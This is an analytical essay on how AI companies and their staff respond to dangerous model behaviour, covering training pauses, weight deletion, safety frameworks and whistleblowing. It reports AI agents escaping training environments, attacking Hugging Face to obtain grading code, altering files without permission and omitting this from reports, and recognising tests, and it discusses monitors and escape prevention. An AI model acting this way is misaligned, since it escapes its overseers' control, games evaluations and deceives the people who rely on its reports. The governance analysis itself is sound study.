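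OpenAI has since made stopping faster. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that in November the company described a mechanism that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, and an automatic stop if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. If these work, most of the remaining delay will be people deciding whether to give the order. Faster stopping would have made little difference in May, because the company did not yet understand that anything was seriously wrong.

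After the September escape, OpenAI also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models beyond the run involved. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers stayed online, so the company could keep earning money. Although training in the run where the escape happened already penalised such behaviour, OpenAI chose not to restart it and planned a new run with more alignment work, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Stopping a run is usually reversible because engineers save copies of the weights as they go, but there is little point in resuming from a copy that has already learned the unwanted behaviour.

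After pausing training of its latest models, OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On 23 October it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

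OpenAI's new guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, call for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to 卜's summary in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team must also look for holes in the argument and write a dissenting report. Senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

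Giving each reviewer a veto is sensible here because mistakenly continuing could do far more harm than a mistaken pause, which wastes time and money. However, all the reviewers work for the company, and OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice at the time.

Anthropic has stopped less of its work. It paused some evaluations after its models broke into outside systems, and 北京商报 reports that it moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training. But in August it maintained that the safeguards described in its 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

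Anthropic reported that it delayed pre-training a new model. This was a good time for a delay, because the model did not exist yet and nobody could steal it. The delay still hurt the company, and its rivals may have used the time to catch up.

### Withdrawing a model in use

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company could restore the previous version, and most users barely had to adjust.

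A sudden withdrawal would be much harder on a hospital or a bank that had built software around the model. An older model that the company still trusts makes a good fallback, but customers need to test their software with it beforehand. Without a fallback, some customers will move to a competitor, whose model may be no safer.

### Deleting the weights

After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that had driven it. The company did not report deleting them, and there are good reasons to wait before doing so.

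Deleting a model may not work. Training leaves many saved copies of the weights, and there may be others in backups or on researchers' clusters. Even if the company found them all, it would still have the data, code and staff that produced the model, and could probably train a similar one. Unless the company also gave up the method, deletion would mostly just delay that. It also couldn't do anything about models elsewhere. OpenAI expects many outside models, including ones with published weights, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

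A deleted model can also still influence its successors. Developers use models to generate training data and to grade the answers of other models. If a dishonest model graded its successor's work, it may have rewarded dishonesty, and deleting the grader would not change what the successor learned. OpenAI therefore asks engineers in its guidelines to make every such use easy to trace, as IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports.

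Deletion may destroy evidence too. OpenAI first indicated that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. According to NPR, investigators from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found that the agents already had a way to cheat, and that most of those involved were trying to get the grading software's source code. The investigators were able to correct OpenAI's account because they had evidence to examine.

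Good logs can record what a model did, but to find out why, researchers may need to run it again under different conditions, which they can't do without the weights. Governments may also want the evidence. CyberScoop reports that fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details about the attack, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena. A company that destroyed relevant material after receiving a subpoena could face charges of obstructing justice.

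The case for deletion is strongest when a company cannot keep the weights safe, for instance because a hostile state has already broken into its network. In most other cases, the company can encrypt every copy, take the copies offline and divide control of the keys among several people. Investigators can still use the model under supervision. If the danger grows, the company can destroy the keys, which makes the encrypted copies useless but does not affect any copies stolen before encryption.

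### Helping a rival or closing down

OpenAI made the best-known promise to give up a race in its 2018 Charter. It said it would stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

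It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by this promise. Its August 2026 statements on slowing development do not mention the clause, although it would have been relevant there. The promise also has a large loophole because OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is ahead and whether that rival is careful enough. The promise does not require OpenAI to help a rival while OpenAI believes it is ahead. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that the model surpassed Anthropic's best and came meaningfully close to AGI, according to Semafor.

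Instead of merging with a leading company, a developer could give its safety research to competitors. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, an informal essay about an imaginary developer called Magma, includes both options. As a last resort, Magma could slow down alone and let others overtake it, which the essay calls "self-destruction". Slowing down would free people and computing power for safety work and make the company's warnings more believable, since few companies ruin their own business for publicity.

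The essay does not recommend doing this early. It argues that Magma should develop new models at nearly full speed until AI makes research on AI software at least three times faster, because earlier models probably pose little extreme risk and slowing down is unlikely to make others follow. The July attack makes it harder to assume that the risk is low, although it fell far short of the takeovers the essay is concerned with.

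Handing over safety research might need only the chief executive's approval. A merger, or a sale of most of the business, would normally need approval from the board and the shareholders, and competition authorities might object to two leading developers combining. Dissolving a company also generally requires a board decision and a shareholder vote.

Closing the company is the most severe measure on the list but not necessarily the safest. The model's weights would be among the company's most valuable assets, and its creditors would want them sold. Many of its researchers would take jobs at rivals. Directors who closed a company because its model was dangerous would first have to decide what to do with the model, or they might pass it to a less scrupulous owner.

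### A failed test two weeks before launch

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on the 15th of the month. Its rules resemble OpenAI's, and it has a board safety committee that can block a launch. On the 1st, in a simulated office, the model changes files it has no permission to touch and leaves this out of its report to the user.

On the morning of the 1st, the head of safety freezes the launch version so that nobody can alter it, and orders a repeat of the test. If the team cannot determine by the 4th whether the failure was real, the company will treat it as real.

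Employees have been using the model for weeks. On the afternoon of the 1st, the head of security cuts off its access to the internet and important internal systems, and asks staff to search the logs for similar behaviour. If they find that the model has altered real files without permission, the on-call team will stop every copy and quarantine the weights.

**4th.** The repeat confirms the failure. In a few days, engineers can have a filter ready that requires the user's approval before risky actions, while retraining would take about six weeks. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the plan to launch with the filter, and each has a veto. The head of safety vetoes it because the filter would block unauthorised changes but would not stop the dishonest reports. The fallback is to retrain.

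On the 8th, the sales team proposes launching on time to 20 trusted customers. That might be reasonable if the company feared misuse by criminals, but here the customers themselves would be at risk. The chief executive delays the launch and keeps the older model on sale. If he had insisted on launching on the 15th, the head of safety could have taken the matter to the board committee.

Six weeks later, the retrained model passes the original test but fails a new version of it, which suggests it has learned to recognise the test. The chief executive cancels the release and informs the board. Engineers trace any training data the model generated and any other models it graded. The company keeps the weights encrypted and offline so that researchers can study why the retraining failed.

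If the security team later concludes that it cannot protect those weights, the board will have to decide whether to destroy the keys. Before it decides, the company's lawyers need to check whether any investigator has a claim on the evidence, and the researchers should run whatever tests they still can.

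## The view that companies should decide under their own safety policies

Everyone with a say in that imaginary launch worked for the company or sat on its board. Many people in the industry think, with good reason, that this is roughly right. The staff who trained a model have its test results and logs, know how to read them, and can switch the model off. When an agent escaped during a training run in September, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to end the run. That was too slow, but a regulator would probably have taken days, because it would first have had to learn of the escape, request the logs and find someone who could interpret them.

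The danger also depends on how carefully developers work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster from AI is not fixed, and that a careful company can lower the risk from its competitors' models as well as its own. He calls this the "Race to the Top." To encourage it, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei does not want companies to decide everything, and he proposes legislation in the same essay. But he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

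Defenders of company control also prefer rules written in advance to improvisation. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at an alert, saw no reason to stop an evaluation and let it continue, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. OpenAI's 30-minute rule takes much of that decision away from whoever is on duty. People who write a rule in advance also don't know whose launch it will disrupt, so they have less reason to weaken it.

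### How a safety framework works

METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. A framework consists mostly of rules that require the company to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing.

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon.

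Staff then test whether the model has reached the threshold. They have to try hard to draw out its abilities, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began asking for an argument, based on all the evidence, that a model was far enough from the threshold. Fixed tests can miss a new danger or flag a model much too early. An argument is easier to adapt but leaves more room for wishful thinking.

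If the model has reached the threshold, the company needs the matching safeguards. For this threshold, Anthropic promises to block dangerous requests and answers with filters, check any user it exempts from the filters, reward people who find ways around the filters, and protect the weights from theft.

The internal review comes next. Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months, and colleagues look for gaps in its evidence and reasoning. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

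Crossing the weapons threshold is fairly easy to imagine, but Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is much harder to apply. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, with automation as a plausible cause in either case.

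Doubling here means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of training by nine. A year at double speed would then multiply it by 81 (nine times nine), not 18. Deciding whether this has happened requires an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which no test can measure directly.

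### Who can stop a model, and who can make an exception

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model. Read literally, this would let the officer block a release that the chief executive wanted. But the officer works for the company, and the policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree.

The policy has no general waiver. The closest provision covers the case where Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk from AI is high but wants to continue because its own models add little to the risk from other companies' models. The chief executive and the officer cannot approve this alone. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, which must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors.

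OpenAI has two overlapping documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under laws such as the EU's AI Act, while the older *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse the decision. The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, and must publicly announce the adjustment.

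According to Google (2026), a committee called the Launch Review forum approves Google DeepMind's model releases. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, has a new section on governance, which the independent analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls "thin". The analysis credits the company with a higher security standard, which adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal or terrorist groups. But it finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. This presumably applies to exceptions as well.

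All three companies leave the ordinary decision to their own employees. They differ more in how easily an outsider could tell who was to blame. At Anthropic it would be one of two people, and at OpenAI a small group of leaders. A forum can approve a release without any one member being accountable for it.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the policy's central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

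The promise remained in the next three versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But the company changed the details around it several times.

Some of those changes look harmless. Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy lists several ways the company had fallen short of it by October 2024, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It argued, believably, that the shorter interval had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality.

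A change in May 2025 is harder to defend, because Anthropic weakened its next security standard eight days before first applying it to a model. Anthropic decided that the standard did not have to protect the model's weights from sophisticated insiders. Its reason, which may be right, was that the weapons scenario it feared involved large numbers of outside users, so a few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference.

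On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would have liked. Two weeks later, it dropped the promise to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the public cares about the total risk from all developers, not the risk from one. It adds that if a careful company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It declined to commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own, although it acknowledged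 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new Risk Reports do make its decisions more transparent, but they don't replace the promise.

The policy now has three commitments that depend on what competitors do. In this table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for AI research.

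| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
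| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

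None of these rows requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. That situation is plausible in the next few years, and it is the one in which Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic is still free to pause. After readers complained that this was unclear, the company added in April that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. That sentence describes the company's attitude, and nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

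Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee speaking for himself, expected some people to be upset. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that it had been easy to think the company was binding itself.

Critics answered that Anthropic's staff had given them that impression. One recalled asking employees about vaguer promises the company had reportedly made not to advance AI capabilities. In almost every conversation, the employees replied that the policy was different because it was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold Anthropic to. Someone also questioned whether Karnofsky had been consistent over time, because he had written a report on reducing AI risk through if-then commitments.

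Karnofsky is right about the text, which gave careful readers fair warning. But the critics have the better argument about trust. If employees call a promise firm whenever someone doubts the company, a reservation in the document does little to excuse them when the company withdraws the promise.

### OpenAI's stricter requirements

OpenAI faced a similar test in the summer of 2026, when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company then began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which had required it to slow down, and cynics would expect the new rules to be looser.

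OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sets requirements for three stages of a model's life: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, and 日本時事新聞 reports that training takes place without an internet connection. For internal deployment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. Before offering the model to customers, it needs protection against both misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model itself, at a much larger scale. The document also covers how the company responds to incidents and discloses them. OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

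The most important change is the attention to alignment. Older frameworks mainly covered what a model could do, so a company could treat a capable but dishonest model much like a capable and honest one, as long as the filters worked. OpenAI can now hold a model back because of how it behaves. It had already done this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

These requirements have the same weakness as Anthropic's old promise, because the company that wrote them can change them. They have been in place at OpenAI for only a few weeks, and nobody yet knows what the company will do if a model fails the alignment tests when it has no other model to compete with a rival's launch.

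### Can a company keep a promise that it is free to rewrite?

Anthropic has issued four further versions of its policy since February, with changes that both added and weakened checks on the company. In April it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped showing unredacted Risk Reports to all regular staff because some of the information had become too sensitive. It promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead, and most staff now get a version with a few redactions. Fewer employees can therefore compare the full report with the public one, which makes it less likely that one of them will notice a misleading omission.

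Anthropic also changed the AI research threshold twice. The July version covers the case where AI tools have made research far faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress is steady because something else is slowing it down. Anthropic decided that this would not count, since the threshold is meant for progress that is likely to keep accelerating. The reasoning makes sense, but the change also made the threshold harder to cross when the company's models were getting close to it.

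METR, an outside reviewer, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but disagreed about how close they were to Anthropic's early warning threshold. It thought it plausible that they had already crossed it.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company explained that it had based the decision on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document released with the model), dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that this model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because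 the card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

This episode is useful for judging the best argument against rigid promises, which is that they tempt staff to understate what a model can do. GovAI observes that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold. If a finding would halt the company's most important project, even honest staff will ask for one more test or read an ambiguous result in the most convenient way. Such pressure could have affected the February decision about Claude Opus 4.6, which was a close call, although there is no evidence that it did.

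By November, Anthropic could admit it had met the threshold without automatically having to stop anything, and it did. That fits the argument well but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic had a separate reason to be candid, since a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be sued. A threshold is also supposed to trigger action, and now that Anthropic has given up the automatic stop, meeting this one may not change how the company behaves.

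A company could make its staff less tempted to avoid finding that a model has crossed the threshold, while still attaching a consequence to crossing it. It could let outsiders make that decision, so that the people who measure the risk aren't affected by the result. Or crossing the threshold could trigger a smaller step, such as a 30-day hold on release while reviewers look at the evidence. Staff would have much less reason to avoid a finding that delayed a release by a month than one that stopped the company's work indefinitely.

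The best evidence for leaving the matter to companies is Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models. It announced the pause on 30 November, less than two weeks after it sold shares to the public. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Amodei wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic did this when shareholders would have preferred good news, which should count against the view that such companies will never give up revenue for safety.

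But the pause covers general release, and Anthropic's spokesperson had argued days earlier that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A company can also end a voluntary pause at its own discretion, and many outsiders do not trust Anthropic with that discretion. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed a statement criticising the risks Anthropic takes. Hendrycks is not a neutral source, since the Center for AI Safety, which is behind his newsletter, led the statement.

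### What would make a policy credible

A company could keep the final decision and still make its policy much easier to trust. The easiest improvement would be to name the people who decide. Anthropic already names two positions, and OpenAI's training guidelines give a veto to each of three senior leaders, but the public doesn't learn from either arrangement who argued against a particular release. If a company published the names of those who approved a model and the number who objected, its leaders would find it harder to ignore a worried head of safety.

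Companies should give proper notice of changes to their safety policies. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Trust, which has no veto, and the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A staff member who joined because of the old promise, or a customer who relied on it, would then learn of the change too late to object. A company could make tighter rules effective immediately but give two or three months' notice of looser ones.

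Anthropic handles its safety goals better, because anyone can check what it promised and whether it delivered. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of old goals, with their dates and results. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for defeating its own weapons filters that would match all the participants in its bug bounty. The page records that Anthropic finished on 6 October and removed the goal from its current list on 19 October.

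Outside review has started to work, but it comes late, and reviewers cannot block a release. The terms of METR's review of the August Risk Report were good. METR received a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR could tell readers if it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. METR published its view almost four months after the date of the models it had assessed. Anthropic must seek a full review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, or if the Trust asks for one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment, which is an interesting experiment but not an outside opinion.

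Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could fix the delay, because an evaluator who sees the test results in the same week as the chief executive can object in time to affect the company's decision. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators.

Finally, companies should publish their exceptions, including accidental ones. The August report disclosed that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the gap lasted 11 months. These filters are among the protections Anthropic had promised to maintain whatever its competitors did, so it can't blame competition for the lapse. It deserves credit for telling the public, and for downgrading its own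 February verdict in the same report. But the policy generally lets Anthropic wait until the next Risk Report, up to six months, to disclose a lapse. A company that wanted people to rely on its safeguards would report a gap like this within days of finding it and say who was responsible for closing it.

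## The view that staff must be ready to act if the company will not

The public learned about Anthropic's missing weapons filters from a report that Anthropic wrote and published on its own schedule. Employees often find out about such problems much sooner, and some people think this gives employees their own responsibility to act. If a company breaks its safety policy, or rewrites it when it becomes inconvenient, its staff may be the only people who know and can still do something about it.

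Events at OpenAI in 2026 support this view. An internal team noticed some of the agents' strange behaviour in late May, almost two months before the company began shutting down the tests. Outsiders couldn't have objected then, because they hadn't heard about it.

Staff have power as well as knowledge, because a frontier developer depends on researchers who are hard to replace and could quickly find another job. They don't always use that power in favour of caution. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back. Their power also may not last. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, and a company whose models can do most of the research would be harmed less if its researchers refused to work.

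Employees owe their company some loyalty because they accept a salary, promise to keep secrets and work with colleagues who rely on that promise. But engineers in many fields also accept a professional duty to put public safety first, and few people think a confidentiality agreement should stop an engineer from warning drivers that a bridge is unsafe.

The philosopher Richard De George proposed a well-known test for when that duty takes priority. Employees may go public if a product threatens serious harm, they have told their superior, and they have tried every channel inside the company, up to the board. They are obliged to go public if they also have documents that would convince an impartial person and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm. AI researchers will often struggle to meet those last two conditions because their worst fears concern models that don't exist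 yet, so under this test many of them are permitted to go public but not obliged to.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the posts, in which Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected AI systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He wrote that the people building them earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that he had heard executives who sounded sensible in the press admit in private that they were afraid.

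Coxon gave a different reason for each company carrying on. Many people at OpenAI, he said, had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

He proposed a coordinated slowdown. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a pace, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarises a WIRED interview in which he suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic start with limits on recursive self-improvement and that international agreements could follow. He ended the thread by asking other researchers whether they would keep their heads down or "take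 this moment to call for different conditions", but he did not ask them to quit.

Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had failed to say what people were supposed to do. That is a little harsh, since Coxon did propose pacing agreements and a ban. But he did not say who would enforce either of them, and a worried member of the public could do very little with his advice.

Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares, according to Axios' *Scoop*. This is a good reason to doubt that the warning was a way of advertising Anthropic's products. He still holds equity in OpenAI, and a slowdown across the industry would probably lower its value.

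Critics had other objections. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, so Coxon had clearly arranged the publicity beforehand. The post also cites reports that he joined Anthropic only in July, which conflicts with his own figure of four months. Neither point matters much, because people with something important to say often talk to a newspaper first, and Coxon had spent most of his three years at OpenAI whichever dates are correct.

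A more serious limitation is that Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and told WIRED that it was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. This seems to contradict his claim that neither company was acting responsibly. He probably meant that joining the race is irresponsible however careful a company is, and that competitive pressure would eventually make even Anthropic cut corners. Coxon was more like a conscientious objector than a whistleblower, since he had no hidden document or broken rule to reveal.

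His most surprising claim was about what his colleagues believed. Within a day, one of them, Evan Hubinger, replied, "Jacob is correct here", and estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. Samuel Marks also supported the account, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called it "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

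Hubinger works at Anthropic and used his own name, so his reply is strong evidence that senior people there hold these beliefs, but much weaker evidence that the beliefs are true. Many serious researchers would put the figure far lower, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, though he isn't a complete outlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Those questions had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's estimate is still more alarming.

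On 13 September Dario Amodei said in a CNN interview that he was much closer to agreeing with Coxon than to disagreeing. But in an essay published the day before, he wrote that pacing AI development "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The blogger paddo quotes both remarks and concludes that Coxon and Amodei agree about the danger but disagree about who should be in control. That seems right. Staff who share Coxon's view would therefore have to change what the company does, because telling Amodei about the risk again would achieve nothing.

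### What staff can lawfully do

The least drastic option is to object internally. This works best when a manager has missed something, because the company can fix the problem before anyone gets hurt, but it works badly if the manager has seen the same evidence and decided to go ahead anyway.

Speaking up can also be risky. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that almost nobody can prove whether the firing was retaliation, and that this uncertainty is itself a warning to her former colleagues.

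An employee can also refuse a task, such as starting a training run. One refusal usually causes only a delay, since the manager can ask someone else. A refusal has much more effect when it comes from a whole team or from a person whose approval the company needs, like one of the three OpenAI leaders who can each veto a run. American employers can generally dismiss people for refusing work, unless the work is illegal or a contract or special law protects the employee.

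Collective letters are safer because a company can't easily fire a thousand people. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns and that whistleblower laws were little help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that banned criticism, create an anonymous route to the board and to regulators, support a culture of open criticism, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

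The letter of July 2026 had many more signatories. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers and Nolan more than 1,300, perhaps because people kept signing. The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, and they asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter is some of the best evidence of how widespread concern is, but its request was mild. Because the request was addressed to the government, senior executives could sign without promising to stop anything.

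Resigning lets people stop contributing to work they think is wrong, and may free them to talk about it. OpenAI used to make speaking out very expensive for people who left. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity. After press coverage, OpenAI backed down and released former employees from such promises. Coxon, by contrast, gave up shares he had not yet received. The risk of either loss can keep people quiet, but a law against taking back vested shares would not help someone in Coxon's position.

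A resignation can attract enormous attention. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. Jan Leike's similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024 reached about 6 million. Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's thread "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. But Lichtenberg warns that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. The public was also already angry about data centres. Coxon's resignation clearly influenced the political debate, but there is no good evidence that it made either company change its plans.

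Staff can also report to a regulator, which may be able to investigate without publishing sensitive information. This is probably the best choice for someone with evidence that the company has broken the law. If the company's conduct is dangerous but legal, the regulator may have no power to act.

Public disclosure reaches everyone, including rivals and criminals, and nobody can reverse it. An employee can limit the damage by describing the danger without explaining how to reproduce it. Coxon's thread contained no technical secrets, but an employee who wanted to prove a specific allegation might have to reveal more.

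### Staying inside

When employees who are worried about safety resign, fewer worried people remain in the company. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris considers what a small minority could achieve by staying. He works at Redwood Research, where he studies ways to use AI models safely even if they are trying to misbehave.

He imagines a rushed company that pays lip service to AI risk but doesn't take seriously the danger that its own models might work against it. Ten employees do take it seriously, but they have little influence and perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. Their safety measures have to use few resources and be easy for colleagues to live with, because colleagues will get rid of anything that makes their work harder. The company will keep the ten only if letting them carry on is easier than firing them.

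Shlegeris thinks the ten could still do a lot. They could gather concrete evidence of danger, which might persuade others to take more precautions, and add measures that make it harder for a model to escape. They could also do alignment research, in the hope of producing a model that people could reasonably trust with more of the work. Worried people outside the company would greatly outnumber them and could help by developing methods that a small team can use.

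The July attack shows why staff readiness to act might matter. OpenAI had monitors but was not running them on the tests that led to the attack, and a few determined employees might have changed that.

One critic, drawing on experience at Google, replied to Shlegeris that almost anything useful disrupts someone else's work. He thought monitoring a company's internal use of its models might be an exception, since it would cause only modest inconvenience. But he guessed that the ten would get closer to 0.3% of the computing power than to 3%.

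OpenAI found that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. At that rate, a team with 3% of the company's computing power could monitor models that used 15% of it. A team with 0.3% could cover only 1.5%, so it would have to guess which experiments were most dangerous and monitor only those.

Other commenters doubted that the ten would find out enough to help. Information already spreads poorly in a large company, and leaders worried about leaks might move the most important work to a small trusted group. If models did most of that work, the leaders would hardly need anyone else. The company might also decide that people who worry about misalignment cause too much trouble, and stop hiring them.

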